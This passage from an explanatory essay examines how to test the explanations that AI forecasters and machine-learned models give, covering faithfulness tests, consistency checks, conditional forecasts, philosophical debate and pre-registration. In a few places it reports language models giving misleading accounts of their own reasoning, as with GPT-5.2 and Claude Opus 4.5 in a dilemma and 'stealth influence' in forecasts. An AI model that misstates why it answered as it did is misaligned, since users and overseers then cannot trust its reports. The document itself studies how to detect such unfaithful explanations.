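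### Objections to these tests

In a July 2026 opinion paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. They mainly criticize tests that alter the input, and they don't discuss predicting a model's other answers.

They first object that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so one changed answer proves little. The objection also applies to Mayne and colleagues, who collected only one answer to each question, so GPT-5.2 might have swerved in the original dilemma on another run. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Matton and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this objection because they sample repeatedly.

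Language models are also sensitive to trivial changes in wording. Removing a comma can change an answer, so an edit to the unemployment rate might move a forecast for reasons unrelated to unemployment. As a control, researchers can reword the question without changing its meaning and check whether editing the unemployment rate moves the forecast more than the rewording does.

The third objection is that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models, for example, still classify the sentiment of a text with every sentiment word removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can itself be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. If an explanation attributes a model's answer to a word, but the model gives the same answer without that word, the explanation is doubtful, so a test that can show this is still useful.

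They also doubt that a language model has any access to the process behind its answers. This seems to conflict with another of Mayne and colleagues' findings, that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge. But a model that generally treats age as important in heart disease will probably both rely on age and name it as a reason. Its explanation would then help a predictor even if the model had not observed its own computation.

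Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest judging explanations partly by whether they help people make decisions, and treating them as arguments that a person can assess. This makes sense for forecasts, because a reader can check an argument about interest rates without knowing how the model used it. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so faithfulness tests are still needed.

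### Few tests on real forecasts

Most of this evidence comes from hiring decisions, medical questions and moral dilemmas. In some of Mayne and colleagues' tasks, the model makes a prediction, such as whether an employee will leave, but it gets a short list of facts and answers yes or no. Forecasters like Mantic's read many documents and give probabilities. Direct tests of the reasons they give are rare.

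*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a test of EF-8B, a forecaster that reads news articles before it answers. For 354 questions, the researchers removed the articles one at a time and measured how much the forecast and the written reasoning changed. If the reasoning is faithful, the two should change together. The researchers were especially interested in articles with "stealth influence", which move the forecast by more than five percentage points but leave the reasoning unchanged.

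The researchers averaged three answers to each version of a question, which may not be enough to detect a shift of five points. If forecasts vary from run to run with a standard deviation of five points, two averages of three answers to the same question would differ by more than five points about 22% of the time, and many apparent cases of stealth influence would be noise. The researchers therefore also compared the shifts with the ordinary variation between answers to an unchanged prompt.

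Removing one article can also fail to reveal information that the forecast depends on. If three articles report the same opinion poll, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the poll determines the forecast. Redundant pathways cause the same problem in ablation. Researchers could avoid it by removing every article that mentions the poll and, as a control, separately removing an equal number of other articles.

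### Checking forecasts against each other

Researchers can also look for mistakes without knowing the outcomes, by comparing a model's forecasts with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the World Cup. If the model also forecasts less than a 50% chance of Argentina surviving the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can yet tell which.

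They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with four such checks:

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Some quantities can only rise or only fall, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
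| Bayes' rule | P(A given B)·P(B) = P(B given A)·P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule. The Bayes' rule result isn't directly comparable with the others, because a difference of more than 4 percentage points counts as a strong violation there, compared with 20 points for negation.

Fluri and colleagues ran similar checks on Leela, a superhuman chess engine, with its search included. Its evaluations were nearly always consistent, but in rare cases rotating or mirroring a position changed its estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points, when it should have made no difference.

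*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks and measured violations by how much a trader could profit from them. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

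One of the ten checks, which they call ExpEvidence, is useful for testing reasons. It requires that

P(A) = P(A given B)·P(B) + P(A given not B)·(1 − P(B))

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check on 45–47% of the sets of questions. It failed a set if its error was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this relation depended heavily on the check. Violations of the rule that P(A)·P(B given A) equals P(A and B) had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with forecast error on two sets of questions. For ExpEvidence, another check, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Part of the relation arises because better models do better at both consistency and accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent on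 one check, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or pass other checks more often.

It is also possible to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks.

### A coherent forecast with a doubtful reason

A made-up example shows how these checks apply to a stated driver. A model gives a recession next year a probability of 0.60 and gives a rise in interest rates before then as the main driver. When asked separately, it gives the rate rise a probability of 0.5, and a recession a probability of 0.62 if rates rise and 0.58 if they don't.

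These forecasts are consistent, since 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.60, so the model passes ExpEvidence. But its forecast chance of a recession differs by only four percentage points depending on whether interest rates rise, which makes its stated reason doubtful.

The check can't detect this because it constrains only the weighted average of the two conditional forecasts. With P(A) at 0.60 and P(B) at 0.5, the gap between them could be anything from −80 to 80 points. Two other models that make the same forecast and name the same driver show the difference:

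| Model | P(B) | P(A given B) | P(A given not B) | P(A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 4 points |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 60 points |
| Third | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 50 points |

The second model's reason is plausible. The third model's forecast would hardly change if interest rates rose, because the model already gives a rise a high probability. But the forecast would drop to 0.11 if they didn't, so it is reasonable to call the expected rise the main driver. The gap is therefore a better measure than how far the forecast moves when B happens.

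The first model's explanation could still be true if "main" means the largest of many small influences. Checking this requires the same numbers for other factors. If falling house prices have a gap of 30 points, interest rates are not the main driver. The claim is true if no factor has a gap above four points, but it then explains very little of the forecast.

A four-point gap could also be noise. If single answers have a standard deviation of five points across runs, it takes about 13 answers to each conditional question for a four-point gap to be twice its standard error.

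These conditional forecasts are also statements by the model, which may have produced them differently from the original 0.60. As a stronger test, researchers could intervene by adding a realistic report that interest rates had risen and asking again for the probability of a recession, then repeating this with a report that rates had stayed level instead. Forecasts near 0.62 and 0.58 would confirm that interest rates have little influence on this forecast. Forecasts of 0.80 and 0.40 would suggest that the model was right to name interest rates as the driver and that its conditional answers were wrong.

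AI forecasters can produce conditional forecasts in bulk. Thinking Machines describe 100,000 forecasts by Mantic's agent of the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500. For each of 50 scenarios, the agent made one forecast as if the scenario happens and another as if it doesn't. A reader could rank the scenarios for a company by the gap between the two forecasts and see whether the one the agent names as most important comes near the top. The agent's ordinary forecast for the company should also lie between the two, because one of the two cases must occur. Checking this doesn't require the scenario's probability.

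### Conditional forecasts and causes

Language models may be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found this about a year earlier, when the models seemed partly to misunderstand what such questions meant. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. Until models improve, a small gap might mean that the model misunderstood the conditional question rather than that its stated reason was false.

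Even a large and accurate gap doesn't show that B causes A. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. That could be correct because a bad economy in 2026 both helps the Democrats win and continues into 2027. The forecast could then legitimately depend on the election result even though the result doesn't affect the economy. B can also cause A without producing a large gap, as with distancing in the epidemic example. If central banks cut interest rates whenever they expect a recession, the gap could be close to zero even if rate rises help to cause recessions.

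As a possible remedy, Alexander describes asking for forecasts under many combinations of conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election, and comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but feasible for an AI. The comparison would still miss any common cause that wasn't included among the conditions.

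To find out whether AI forecasters can do this, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as many times as they like, so they can measure the effect of the change. The same set-up could test stated drivers. If a model forecasts a war and names a shortage of iron as the main reason, researchers could add iron to the saved game and count how often war still breaks out. They could then add the iron to the model's briefing, changing nothing else, and see whether its forecast moves.

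## Judging an explanation before the outcomes arrive

Researchers can't rerun a monsoon or an election with one condition changed, as they can when they reload a saved game and add iron to it. They may have to wait years for enough outcomes to test an explanation itself, even if the forecaster has an excellent record and the explanation has passed every test of faithfulness. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what such an explanation is worth in the meantime.

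### A perfect forecaster, faithfully described

Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness can't show how a phenomenon works. In a simple case from *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022), two programs compute factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. One sets up the whole chain of multiplications before carrying out any of them, while the other multiplies as it goes and keeps a running product.

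Suppose some process in nature worked like the second program, and researchers trained a model that happened to work like the first. The model would never make a wrong forecast. A faithful explanation would correctly describe its chain of multiplications, but researchers who took this as a description of nature would be wrong. If their model had worked like the second program, they would have been right on the same evidence. Oh and Jin conclude that the researchers would then be right by luck, which isn't knowledge. More outcomes couldn't show which program matches nature, because the two programs agree on every input. Outcomes can distinguish forecasters A and B, whose forecasts differ once sea temperature and wind diverge.

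One possible way around this is to build known structure into the model, as Lemos and colleagues did with Newton's second and third laws. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that generic networks don't represent their targets in the scientific sense, but that networks designed from theory can. Oh and Jin reply that the structure then comes from the researchers' assumptions and not from the explanation. That is true of the two laws of motion, but Lemos and colleagues also recovered the law of gravitation, which nobody had built in, so assumptions and data together can yield new structure.

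*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends a more optimistic view, using GraphCast as its example. It argues that predictive success is evidence of "quasi-representations" inside a model, meaning internal states that would count as representations of the world if they were also *about* it, as a map is about a country. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which part of the world the states correspond to. For example, the success of the orbit network that fitted ellipses wasn't evidence that it had found the force of gravity.

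### Explanations as leads

In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, Mengaldo (2024) is more concerned with finding new ideas than with proof. He calls the data that a model relied on the "machine view" and suggests that experts compare it with the "human view", or existing theory. Where the two differ, the experts have a hypothesis to investigate. He requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable. But he assumes that the model is causal, which is much of what Oh and Jin say must be shown, and he accepts that spurious patterns could lead scientists to pursue wrong answers.

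Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo write in *Explainable AI* (2026) that explanation methods, combined with foundation models, allow "the extraction of causal mechanisms". They also warn that an attribution map can give a false sense of understanding. Mengaldo is more cautious in *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026), an announcement from NUS CDE, his engineering college in Singapore. He calls an explanation of a model "only a lead".

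Sullivan attributes the problem to *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents. Her example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. Anyone can follow every move, but the model showed only how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences. Limited evidence that such preferences affect real cities came many years later.

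She then compares three equally opaque neural networks. One classifies photographs of moles and has strong outside support, because doctors already know how a mole's appearance relates to skin cancer. Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has less outside support. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected this was because routine screening had made the frequency of tests uninformative. That suggests Deep Patient relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

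The third network guessed from dating-site photographs which of two people was openly gay. With five photographs of each person, it was right for 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to exposure to hormones before birth and predicts differences in facial features. But they also said that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming.

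Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan's diagnosis is wrong. Jensen thinks a trained network is already grounded in real data, and that researchers lack knowledge of the mechanism behind the relationships it found. The North Tropical Atlantic fits this description well, since its relation to El Niño is in the record and the dispute is over the mechanism. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, likewise doubt that a well-supported link is enough. Much evidence connects AlphaFold2 to real proteins, and it predicts their structure very well, but it doesn't explain how they fold.

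These views conflict less than their wording suggests. Oh and Jin accept an explanation as a candidate hypothesis if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested against the phenomenon. Mengaldo's leads meet the last condition whenever someone can devise a test. Boge and Mosig require such a test, and even Vinuesa and colleagues want researchers to validate explanations rigorously.

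The important remaining disagreement is about how often the leads are right, which we can't establish by philosophical argument. If one lead in three is true, evidence that favours a lead by 20 to 1 raises its probability of being true to 91%. If one in 100 is true, the same evidence raises it to only 17%. There may be few confirmed cases to count. Mengaldo told NUS CDE that identifying an unknown mechanism and confirming it independently would be "a meaningful milestone", which suggests his group hadn't yet done so.

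### Thirty-six cases, or 364 seasons

If two accounts of what drives an event imply different probabilities for it, outcomes can distinguish between them, but slowly. Suppose the event has a 70% chance on the first account and a 50% chance on the second, and the first is true. Each time the event happens, the odds in favour of the first account are multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each time it doesn't, by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In ten typical cases the event happens seven times, which multiplies the odds by 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, so odds that started even would be only about 2.3 to 1.

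Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The average evidence from one case is

0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082 nats

where a nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural ones. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so it takes about 36 cases on average to reach them.

A record of 36 cases doesn't guarantee the right conclusion, because the number of events in it varies by chance. About 9% of records that size would favour the false account, and slightly under half would favour the true one by odds of 20 to 1 or better.

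If the accounts give different probabilities in only one season in ten, collecting 36 useful cases takes about 364 seasons, but forecasters typically test on 20 to 30. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the cases are independent, one of the two accounts is exactly right and the odds start even. An account that names a surprising driver might start at odds of 1 to 10, and would then need about 64 cases to reach 20 to 1. Sullivan adds in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a model needs stricter outside validation when its mistakes would do more harm. Reaching a stricter standard of 100 to 1 takes about 56 cases from even odds.

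Sharper disagreement shortens the wait much more than a lower standard does:

| Probability on the true account | Probability on the false account | Evidence per case (nats) | Average cases for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.082 | 36 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.65 | 1 |

The last row is close to what Boge and Mosig consider a decisive test, in which a result has a probability near 1 under one account and near 0 under its rival. Their example is Robert Brown, who saw grains from pollen moving in water. A vital force in living matter could have explained the motion, but that explanation failed when Brown saw inanimate material move in the same way.

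The forecast event may never provide such a sharp test. But an explanation of what drives the event usually has other implications, and some of them are testable now.

### Cases already in the record

The cases that would decide between two explanations may already have occurred. The British navy began giving all its sailors lemons against scurvy in 1797, but the remedy failed from time to time for more than a century afterward. "Citrus juice prevents scurvy" and "something in fresh lemons prevents scurvy" imply the same thing about fresh lemons but different things about boiled juice and West Indian limes. The navy also used those, and they were the cases where the remedy failed. The identification of vitamin C in the 1930s explained why.

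Boge and Mosig describe such a search for a driver that came from a machine-learned model. Feldmann and colleagues had trained models to predict which chemical compounds act on two given proteins instead of one. Shapley values showed that, for some pairs of proteins, the models relied on certain substructures, including caffeine. A few compounds containing caffeine acted on only one protein, and the models misclassified almost all of them as acting on two, which is good evidence that the models used caffeine.

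Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature to find out whether caffeine also matters in the body. A 2008 study had found that a different set of molecules built around caffeine acted on both proteins of one such pair, monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left.

That claim is too strong, because the misclassified compounds show that caffeine alone isn't enough, and a search for confirming studies can miss the failures. It is also narrow, because in earlier work, models trained on one pair of proteins typically did no better than guessing on another pair. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest a better test, comparing a large and varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a control group that doesn't. Jürgen Bajorath, who worked on the earlier study, argues that explaining a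 prediction doesn't confirm a causal relationship, according to the Lamarr Institute's *AI in the Natural Sciences*.

Distant cases can also refute a stated driver, as chest X-rays from new hospitals did in the example of the markers. This worked because the researchers knew where the images came from, so they could tell where the link between marker and disease was likely to stop holding.

### Consequences that appear earlier

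Some consequences of an explanation can be observed long before the outcome is known. For example, a network that diagnoses cancer from microscope images can come with a heatmap of the regions that most influenced it, and readers would naturally take those regions to contain the tumour. Waiting to see how the patient fares would be a slow and indirect way to test whether they do.

Boge and Mosig describe a quicker test, based on a proposal by Schuhmacher and colleagues. Researchers cut the highlighted regions out of the tissue sample and check them for the mutations and gene activity typical of cancer. As a control, they could do the same with regions the heatmap did not highlight. Suppose 90% of tumour regions carry a certain mutation, compared with 20% of other regions in such samples. Based on the table's figures, three highlighted regions from different patients would be enough on average.

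Boge and Mosig say researchers can run this test, but they don't report how often heatmaps pass it. They also point out that researchers learn more from it about the model than about cancer, because pathologists already know what tumours are.

When the explanation is about the world, an early consequence usually tests only one step in it. If a model's developers say that wind brings the moisture that later falls as rain, researchers can use weather station readings to confirm within days that the air became moister. That would rule out an explanation in which the wind carries no moisture. It wouldn't show that the rain depended on the extra moisture, so researchers should choose an early consequence that the rival explanation doesn't share.

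### Acting on the driver

If the record contains no cases of disagreement, an experiment can create them. The clearest quantitative example comes from turbulence, the chaotic motion of air or water that causes much of the drag on aircraft and in pipes. *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning* (2025) used SHAP to identify the flow structures that mattered most to a network's predictions, then trained a second AI system to control the flow and rewarded it for reducing those structures.

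They compared this system with others they had rewarded for different targets. Two of the targets were structures fluid physicists have long studied: streaks, which are long strips of fast or slow fluid near a wall, and Q events, which are bursts of fluid towards or away from the wall.

| Target of the control system | Drag reduction | Net energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Structures identified with SHAP | 33.7% | 30.6% |
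| Drag itself | about 32% | about 26% |
| Q events | about 27% | about 26% |
| Streaks | about 21% | about 18% |

(The paper gives the other systems' results as relative differences from the SHAP-based one, and the approximate figures follow from those.)

Vinuesa and colleagues take this as a sign that the SHAP-based approach "tackles the root rather than the symptom". The comparison with Q events and streaks supports them, because if reducing any prominent structure had worked equally well, the SHAP values would have added nothing. The SHAP-based system was also the only one to beat a standard method, opposition control, in a different kind of flow without retraining.

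But it reduced drag by less than two percentage points more than the system that targeted drag directly, and most of its advantage came from using half as much power. One reward can also work better than another because it is easier to learn from, even if it isn't closer to the cause. Rewarding a system for reducing randomly chosen structures of the same size would help show how much the SHAP values contributed. The flows were also simulated, so the result confirms a driver in the simulation's equations. Those equations describe real fluids well, but a wind tunnel experiment would be a further test.

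A follow-up paper, *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (Tonti, 2026), used SHAP values from two networks, one predicting friction at the wall and the other pressure there. Its controller reduced drag by 34.44% and saved 34.01% of the energy, with very little power spent on control. Tonti found that the controller acted mainly when the pressure at the wall was near zero. Near-zero pressure is a new stated driver, this time of the controller's actions. Researchers could easily test it by writing a simple rule that acts only at those moments and measuring how much of the saving it achieves.

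### Fixing the claim in advance

All of these tests are weaker if the researchers choose the claim after seeing the result. Suppose they examine 20 false drivers, each of which has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one driver will pass, and a paper that reports only the drivers that passed will look convincing.

To prevent this, researchers can register the claim before looking at the new data. The record should name the driver and the rival account, give the probability each implies for specified cases, and state what result would count against the driver. Researchers can still check the odds after every case, because if the probabilities are fixed in advance, the chance that a false account will ever lead the true one by 20 to 1 is at most 5%.

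Registration also separates a prediction from a restatement. Boge and Mosig describe a network that recognises a particular type of tumour, with heatmaps that highlight mucus-rich tissue. Researchers already had a mechanism linking such tissue to that type and used it to interpret the heatmaps, so the agreement between the heatmaps and the mechanism couldn't test the mechanism. If the heatmaps had pointed to an unfamiliar kind of tissue, researchers could have predicted what they would find in new samples and then checked.

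Publication can have a similar effect if it fixes a claim before the case that tests it. Google chose its search terms and published its account of flu searches before the H1N1 pandemic began in spring 2009, so that spring was a fair test of the original system, which failed. The rebuilt version succeeded on the same weeks, but this was not a fair test because Google built it after they had passed.

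The aftershock network's map, published in 2018, suggested that stress shadows are missing near the fault. The Ridgecrest earthquake struck California the following year, and Hardebeck and Harris's later study of its aftershocks supported the idea. But DeVries and colleagues hadn't specified how many aftershocks to expect in the shadows, or how few would have counted against the idea, so it is hard to say how strong the support is.
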